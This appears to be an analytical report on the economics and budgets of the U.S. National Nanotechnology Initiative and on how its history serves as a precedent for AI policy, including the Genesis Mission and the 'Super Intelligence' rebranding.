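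Lux's 2004 report put that year's nanotechnology revenue at $158 billion. Of this, $146 billion came from what Lux called established processes, which manufacturers had used for decades and which happened to produce nanoscale features. This group included chips with small features. New materials such as quantum dots, and the products that contained them, brought in less than $13 billion. The National Research Council could not verify the basis for any of these numbers, but the split suggests that over nine-tenths of the market then owed little to the novelty that officials were promoting.

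### Why one count gives $3 trillion and another $42 billion

Kiley (2022), in *Impact of the NNI on the U.S. economy*, used a much smaller figure from the 2017 Economic Census. More than 3,700 American companies, with 171,000 employees, reported nanotechnology research and development as their main business, and their revenue totaled $42 billion. Roco's figure of about $3 trillion for 2020 is 71 times as large.

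Some of the gap arises because the two figures cover different places and years. Roco's total is for the whole world, and he puts the American share at $750 billion. If that share grew at a steady rate from the $284 billion he gives for 2013, it was about $500 billion in 2017. That is still about 12 times the census figure, and the remaining difference comes from what each method counts.

Experts estimate what fraction of an industry's output needs nanotechnology to be competitive, and Roco counts that output at full price. More precisely, he counts the price of the first device or system that contains the nanoscale part, because the part's own value is hard to separate. By this method, about half of American pharmaceutical revenue counted as nanotechnology in 2020, along with every mRNA vaccine. A drug counts at its full price even if a nanoscale coating adds only a twentieth to its value.

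The census counts specialist firms and, as Kiley points out, misses nearly all the large companies that use nanotechnology. A company may choose only one industry code, so a chipmaker that spends billions on nanoscale research will probably file under semiconductors and add nothing to the $42 billion.

The initiative later commissioned a study from a consultancy, the Parnin Group, whose revenue estimate depends heavily on which industries it counts. *Small science, big impact on the U.S. economy* (Kiley, 2023) reports that selected nanotechnology companies earned between $67 billion and $83 billion in the United States in 2022. Including semiconductors and microelectronics roughly quadrupled the total, to between $268 billion and $297 billion.

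Job estimates do not provide an independent check on the revenue estimates. Roco's figure of six million nanotechnology workers worldwide is his revenue total divided by $500,000 per worker.

None of these totals is a return on public money, though supporters often present them that way. Kiley notes that one year's $42 billion exceeds the $38 billion the government had invested over two decades. The National Academies' *Quadrennial Review of the National Nanotechnology Initiative (2025)* compares nearly $1 trillion in company revenue from 2002 to 2022 with about $40 billion in federal spending. But revenue includes production costs and sales that companies would have made without the initiative. According to Roco, private spending on nanotechnology research in the United States has also exceeded public spending since 2006. Estimating a return would require tracing grants to inventions and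 inventions to sales. The National Research Council found in 2006 that this was impossible because agencies did not link their patent and licence records to their spending.

### Quantum dots, lipid nanoparticles and chips

Without those records, the initiative's contribution has to be judged one technology at a time. When announcing its latest assessment, PCAST (2023), the president's council of science advisers, called the initiative "a driving force" behind microelectronics and mRNA vaccines. The National Academies list eight Nobel prizes that drew on nanotechnology, including those for quantum dots and mRNA vaccines, but add that the research took place decades before the awards.

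Quantum dots are older than the initiative. Alexei Ekimov in the Soviet Union and Louis Brus at Bell Labs discovered them in the early 1980s, and in 1993 Moungi Bawendi's group at MIT found a way to make dots of uniform size, which mattered because a dot's size determines its colour. Televisions using the dots went on sale in 2013. In between, researchers had to make the dots brighter, more stable and cheaper, and American universities did some of that work with federal grants. It is reasonable to credit the initiative with part of this development, though not with the discovery.

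The initiative can claim less credit for lipid nanoparticles, the tiny balls of fat that carry fragile RNA into cells. The Covid vaccines from Pfizer and Moderna depend on them. Much of the development took place in Vancouver, in Pieter Cullis's laboratory at the University of British Columbia and in companies that grew out of it. American agencies paid for important work on the RNA itself, including research by Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman at the University of Pennsylvania. They won the 2023 Nobel prize for chemical changes that stop the immune system from attacking the RNA, but this was ordinary biomedical research, whether or not it was budgeted as nanotechnology. The federal office for medical emergencies (BARDA) later reported nearly $5 billion of Covid spending from 2020 to 2022 as nanotechnology, but the particles already worked by then, since an RNA drug that used them had reached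 American patients in 2018.

Chips are the largest item in the revenue counts and the hardest to credit to the initiative. The industry had planned how to make features smaller than 100 nanometres before 2001, and Lux was right to call the industry's methods established. Federal money helped less directly. After 2005 NSF worked with a consortium of chip companies on devices that might replace the current transistor, and students trained in publicly funded clean rooms went on to work in the industry. The National Academies argue that mass production of chips would have been impossible without early investment in fabrication and measurement. That is plausible, but much of that investment came before the initiative.

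The case for the shared laboratories is stronger and doesn't depend on guesses about market share. By 2025 the agencies supported five Energy Department centres, 16 university sites and two specialist laboratories, where thousands of researchers a year used instruments that few could afford alone. Some of these sites had existed in earlier forms, but the initiative paid to build and expand the network.

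Nanotechnology research also grew, though faster outside the United States. Roco counts 11.5 times as many nanotechnology papers worldwide in 2020 as in 2000, while the American share fell from 25% in 2010 to about 13% in 2022. But American authors still contributed to about 65% of the nanotechnology papers in three leading journals in 2022.

### Budgets from 2007 to 2026

Annual funding peaked at about $1.9 billion in 2010 and had fallen by $478 million, or 25%, by 2016, according to the Congressional Research Service (2016). It recovered to $2.07 billion in 2021, excluding emergency Covid money, and to $2.25 billion in 2024. The 2024 figure is a record in nominal dollars, but consumer prices rose by about 44% between 2010 and 2024, so the 2010 funding was worth more.

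President Biden requested $2.235 billion for 2025, a record according to the National Science and Technology Council's *The National Nanotechnology Initiative Supplement to the President's 2025 Budget* (2024). Based on what Congress enacted, the agencies now estimate that 2025 spending was $2.122 billion. President Trump requested $1.449 billion for 2026, almost a third less than that estimate.

| Agency ($ million) | 2024 actual | 2025 request | 2025 estimate | 2026 request |
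| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| National Institutes of Health | 765 | 904 | 762 | 459 |
| Energy | 470 | 458 | 448 | 368 |
| National Science Foundation | 453 | 431 | 404 | 131 |
| Defense (now War) | 374 | 336 | 361 | 394 |
| National Institute of Standards and Technology | 53 | 54 | 45 | 38 |
| NASA | 80 | 5 | 57 | 27 |
| All others | 53 | 48 | 46 | 31 |
| Total (as published, with rounding) | 2,248 | 2,235 | 2,122 | 1,449 |

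The request would have cut NSF's nanotechnology funding by two-thirds and increased Defense's. The agencies have not yet published what they spent in 2026. Congress rejected most of the proposed cuts to NSF's overall budget, giving it about $8.75 billion for the year instead of the $3.9 billion the president requested, so NSF probably spent well above the requested $131 million on nanotechnology.

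The definition of nanotechnology still affects the totals. In late 2024 the agencies expected to report $2.118 billion for that year, but they later reported $130 million more. NASA accounts for $69 million of the difference because it began including previously unreported work from its science division. Officials conceded in the 2025 supplement that deciding what is nanotechnology "can be challenging".

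The official cumulative total of nearly $47 billion includes the 2026 request and, almost certainly, the Covid money. The Congressional Research Service counted $20.9 billion up to 2015. Even if agencies had spent as much in each of the next ten years as they did in 2024, the total with the 2026 request would be only about $45 billion. Without the request and the Covid money, the initiative had cost roughly $40 billion by the end of fiscal year 2025.

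### The 2025 review

By the 2020s, the initiative's reviewers agreed that nanotechnology had matured but disagreed about what the government should do next. In 2023 PCAST called the field "fully established" and advised the president to work with Congress to end the 2003 Act or substantially revise it. The National Academies' review committee, in a report released in May 2025, also described nanotechnology as "no longer an emerging scientific area", but it opposed ending the Act. It recommended that Congress renew the programme within two years as the "National Nanotechnology Infrastructure", with money to repair and expand the shared laboratories.

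Most of the committee's members were specialists who use or run such facilities, or work close to people who do, so they could be expected to value the laboratories highly, but their evidence on costs is concrete. Each of NSF's 16 university sites received about $1 million a year. A modern transmission electron microscope costs $3 million to $4 million, plus $200,000 to $300,000 a year for a service contract, so no site could replace one from its NSF grant. The committee also saw a political weakness in the broad definition of nanotechnology that had won the initiative many supporters, because no single agency or discipline will defend the budget of a field that belongs to every discipline.

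In April 2026 the National Science and Technology Council reported that the recommendations were "under consideration". Eighteen days before the review came out, the White House had sent Congress a 2026 budget request that would have cut NSF's spending on nanotechnology infrastructure from $25.4 million to $4.2 million. The cut would have left each of the 16 sites with an average of about $260,000, enough for one microscope's service contract.

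## How the episode is used as a precedent for AI

Congress linked nanotechnology with AI long before essayists did. As Klaessig (2021) notes in *Traversing Technology Trajectories*, the 2003 Act that established the initiative in law listed "developing artificial intelligence which exceeds human capacity" among the ethical concerns officials should consider. Most writers who compare the two now use nanotechnology's past to think about AI's future. Some ask how to govern AI, and others ask whether the investment boom will last.

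### Advice about governing AI

In 2023 two scholars of innovation, Maynard and Dudley, wrote in The Conversation that nanotechnology had been "the artificial intelligence of its time". In their account, people in the field had seen the public turn against genetically modified crops and feared the same reaction, so they brought in activists, educators and other outsiders. This helped nanotechnology to thrive. Maynard and Dudley think AI is going wrong by comparison, because the White House has mainly consulted the heads of AI companies and Senate hearings have favoured technical experts. They argue that people who don't know how a technology works can often understand its implications.

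That last point doesn't depend on the history, which is weaker evidence for it than they suggest. Maynard co-chaired the government's working group on nanotechnology's health and environmental effects, so he is partly assessing his own work. It is hard to see how consulting outsiders helped chipmakers shrink transistors or Vancouver chemists develop lipid nanoparticles. Not everyone got a hearing, either, since Congress dropped the study of molecular manufacturing that Drexler's allies wanted.

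Klaessig, who represented a chemical company on several nanotechnology committees, says concern about safety came late, in 2002 and 2003. He is mainly interested in what happens when a promise that won funding reaches a regulator. Roco has recalled that he had five months in 1999 to persuade five or six agencies to make nanotechnology a top priority. He offered senior officials a "surprise", such as rockets 30% lighter for NASA, because "if it's an improvement people are not interested". Klaessig considers this acceptable exaggeration because the officials knew how budget requests work.

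The Environmental Protection Agency had to take the promises more literally. It has 90 days to assess a new chemical, and it usually supplements the safety data with results from similar chemicals already on the market. But the initiative had defined nanotechnology by its novel properties. If a nanoparticle really behaved differently from earlier materials, those results might be worthless, and its new properties might include toxicity. The agency ended up asking each maker of carbon nanotubes for its own safety data. The Food and Drug Administration coped better, because it already makes drug companies prove their claims in stages.

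Klaessig expects AI to resemble nanotechnology in its shifting definitions and sweeping promises. He expects its experience with regulators to differ, because responsibility for AI may be spread over many agencies and industry bodies. He wrote before ChatGPT and used the driverless car as his main example, but his argument still applies. For example, a company that tells investors its model performs like a doctor gives regulators a reason to examine the model as they would a doctor.

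In 2017 Luke Muehlhauser wrote *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth* for Open Philanthropy, to help the foundation support young fields, above all research on the risks of advanced AI. (He dates the nanotechnology initiative to George W. Bush in 2003, confusing that year's Act with the programme Clinton had started.) Drexler's molecular nanotechnology was his example of a field that stayed small. He suggests that its advocates courted the public before they had done much technical work and spoke dismissively of chemists, who responded by shutting them out. He also allows that doubts about feasibility may be the whole explanation.

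His examples of scientists shutting people out all come from cryonics, the freezing of dead people in the hope of reviving them, which he discusses in the same passage. Nanotechnology's history also provides some, including the industry lobbyist's dismissal of Drexler in 2003. But AI safety has not followed the same path because, as Vermeer (2024) observes in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, AI's own researchers and developers are often the ones pointing out its risks.

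Vermeer's report for the research organisation RAND also suggests that people who propose rules for AI seldom think of nanotechnology. He examines four precedents (nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering), which he chose mainly because influential people were already proposing to borrow from how governments had handled them. Sam Altman of OpenAI, for instance, had suggested a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency. Vermeer was writing about governance, so he had no reason to cover nanotechnology's more common use, as a warning about hype.

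### Advice about the boom

Gizmodo's *Remember When Nanotech Was the Next Big Thing?* appeared in January 2025, just after a cheap Chinese chatbot had cut the chipmaker Nvidia's market value by $600 billion. Nvidia's shares passed their earlier peak within six months. The article compared Altman's writing with a statement by the venture capitalist Steve Jurvetson from the mid-2000s. Both men likened their technology to the Industrial Revolution and promised a new phase of Moore's law, the long-running growth in the number of transistors on a chip. The article concluded that nanotechnology had stayed in use after investors lost interest, and that AI would probably stay too.

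The essay *Nanotechnology was the AI of the 2000s. What can we learn?* offers three reasons why nanotechnology survived its own publicity. The public image of tiny machines was separable from the useful chemistry, so the image could fail without harming the work. Companies could drop the word "nano" and sell better televisions. Public funders, who spent about $45 billion over 25 years, could wait for results. The author, who studied nanotechnology at university, thinks AI is worse placed in each respect because a chatbot is both the public image and the product, the field's name contains its grandest claim, and most of the money is private.

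The point about money is the strongest, while the one about names is doubtful because products have been losing the AI label for decades. Spellcheck came out of Stanford's AI laboratory in 1971, as Gizmodo mentions, and hardly anyone now calls it AI. The essay also misattributes two promises from Clinton's State of the Union address to the announcement of the initiative. One of them, a device that translates foreign languages as fast as people talk, has since been achieved through AI rather than molecular machines.

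In *Whatever Happened to Nanotechnology?*, Tim Harper looks back on two decades in the business. He founded Cientifica, which sold nanotechnology market reports, and co-founded NanoSight, which made instruments for measuring nanoparticles. He thinks governments were right that nanotechnology mattered but overestimated how fast it would become a visible industry. In 2003 his firm was already warning that a "nanotechnology market" covering everything from cosmetics to semiconductors was close to meaningless. He makes the same complaint about AI forecasts that add together chips, call centres and drug discovery. The wide range of nanotechnology revenue counts, from $42 billion to $3 trillion, supports his complaint. Harper also warns that comparing the two technologies becomes lazy if people push it too far.

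### The American AI programmes

The National AI Initiative Act of 2020 is the closest copy of the nanotechnology programme. Agencies pay for AI research from their own budgets, and the Act set up an office and committees to coordinate them. The Act's *Definitions* section in the U.S. Code defines AI as a "machine-based system" that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of objectives set by people.

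In January 2025 President Trump ordered officials to write an AI action plan within 180 days. The order (Federal Register, 2025) made it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" and kept the 2020 definition of AI. The plan came out in July. According to the government's website, *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan*, it covers innovation, infrastructure, and diplomacy and security, and winning the AI race will bring "a new Golden Age". Most of the plan concerns helping companies build, use and export AI.

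The Genesis Mission is a better comparison because it is a research programme. Trump launched it on 24 November 2025 with a White House order, *Launching the Genesis Mission*, which called for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". McKenzie (2025) reported that officials also compared it with the Apollo programme. The Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme each had a single goal and reached it.

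The Energy Department leads the Genesis Mission. It is to build a computing platform that uses the government's scientific data to train large general-purpose models. It is also to create AI agents that test hypotheses and automate research, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Executive Order Launches AI Genesis Mission*. At the launch, the department promised to "double the productivity and impact" of American science and engineering within a decade.

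Trump's order set no budget and came amid large cuts to research grants, as Scientific American's *U.S. Launches Apollo-Style Mission to Harness AI and Big Data* pointed out. By July 2026 the Genesis Mission had grown to $5 billion, with several agencies contributing, according to Washenko's *US outlines its $5 billion Genesis Mission to boost science with AI* (2026). That month the Department of Energy announced nearly 300 projects in energy, discovery science and national security, chosen from applications that came from all 50 states (*Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects*, 2026).

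More money followed in October, including $159 million for larger second-phase projects and $96 million for early-career researchers (Graham, 2026, *Energy debuts new Genesis Mission, quantum computing initiatives*). Companies including Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google contributed AI tools and computing credits worth $2.4 billion (Wilkinson, 2026, *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission*).

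Trump's most conspicuous AI order of 2026, announced in the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) of 29 September, replaced the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". The government now prefers the new term in official documents, as Compton (2026) explains in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*.

### How well the cases match

The organisers of the nanotechnology initiative argued that companies would not pay for research whose rewards were so distant, but companies are paying for AI. By January 2025, venture investors had put hundreds of billions of dollars into AI, compared with billions into nanotechnology, according to Gizmodo. Nobody expected the initiative to pay taxpayers a dividend, but investors who put $100 billion into data centres and want 10% a year need $10 billion in annual profit. The early nanotechnology programme also had no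 close counterpart to the corporate gifts to Genesis, which include free computing credits for scientists that also help companies recruit customers.

The timescales differ too. Clinton warned that some of his goals might take 20 years or more. By the time Trump launched Genesis, scientists and office workers were already using AI every day.

Both labels can be applied to a wide range of work. The official definition of nanotechnology covered much of chemistry, and the 2020 definition of AI covers spam filters. Researchers have usually kept the word "superintelligence" for a system far better than people at almost every intellectual task, but the government now applies it to everything it used to call AI. In July 2026 the Energy Department described its Genesis awards as "AI-driven scientific discovery". Nine days after the September order, the department's *Energy Department Announces New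 Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) described 18 more awards in the same programme as "Super Intelligence (SI) for science".

Rivalry with other countries helped win support for both nanotechnology and AI. Roco's group cited Japanese and European spending as one reason among several to fund nanotechnology. Trump's AI documents make winning the AI race the main goal, and the government has backed that goal by restricting exports of advanced chips. Rivalry can justify spending whether or not the promised benefits arrive, so it is poor evidence that they will.

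The extreme risks are harder to compare. Bill Joy feared self-replicating assemblers, which the initiative did not fund and nobody has built, so Congress could deal with the danger by asking for advice on standards. AI companies, however, are trying to build the kind of system that worries people. *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance* (Cameron, 2026) reports that Trump responded in June 2026 with an order asking them to give the government up to 30 days to assess their most advanced models before release. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the June order mainly emphasizes defending government computers and critical infrastructure from attack. The administration still prefers cooperation to rules. When it presented the September order with an industry accord, the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles,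 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

### Was nanotechnology's hype a sign of AI's?

Jurvetson and Altman did use similar language, but promoters have compared many technologies with the Industrial Revolution, including some that deserved the comparison. The similarity therefore doesn't show whether AI is hyped, which has to be judged on evidence about AI itself. The claim that nanotechnology was overhyped is also weaker than critics assume. Engineers have met Clinton's promise about storing text, and the NSF's trillion-dollar forecast came true if chips count as nanotechnology.

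The evidence from 2026 on AI's capability counts against the charge. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported that OpenAI had released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture that October, with a version for the proof-checking program Lean. The result implies that, on the usual assumptions, no fast method can do even slightly better than the standard approximations for many optimisation problems. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof uses a completely new construction. In November, AI also helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open since 1859. Molecular manufacturing had no results like these twenty years after Drexler's first book.

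A sceptic can accept all of this and still expect investors to lose money. Proving a theorem does not show how much a company will earn, and Harper lists obstacles to turning technical ability into revenue, including reliability, liability, the cost of power and chips, and organisations that resist change. Quantum dots and nanoscale chips worked, yet nanotechnology revenue fell far short of Lux Research's forecasts, and AI could disappoint forecasters in the same way even if it does everything its engineers claim.

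The promise to double scientific productivity in ten years, which requires growth of about 7% a year, is much harder to check than Clinton's goal of fitting the Library of Congress's information into a device the size of a sugar cube. Scientists have no agreed way to measure productivity. If officials count papers, scientists can meet the target by using AI to write more of them.

### Language and funding

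The nanotechnology episode better supports a narrower lesson, that a government can adopt the language of a vision while funding something else. Officials talked of arranging atoms one by one, but no agency was responsible for developing a molecular assembler.

Genesis shows this pattern only in part. Trump's order promised to use AI to speed up research, and the Energy Department is paying for projects that do so. The mission also has a lead department and a plan for a shared platform, whereas the nanotechnology initiative had a small coordinating office. But its nearly 300 separate projects resemble the initiative's scattered grants more than the Manhattan Project. If they receive most of the money and the platform stays small, Drexler's complaint about "a collection of uncoordinated science projects" will apply to Genesis too.

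It is also unclear how much of the Genesis Mission's funding is new. Darío Gil, who runs the mission, rejected reports that his office was diverting research funds to it (Zhang 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*). Detailed budget figures could settle the question, and they are worth requesting because part of nanotechnology's early growth came from relabeling existing spending.

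The new official name fits the pattern better, since the government now uses "Super Intelligence" for grants to apply AI in energy research. But the consequences are likely to differ. When the initiative left out molecular manufacturing, hardly anyone else would fund a serious test of it, and the central claims about it are still untested. Several AI companies, by contrast, openly say they are trying to build superintelligence in the researchers' sense, and they are spending their investors' money on it.
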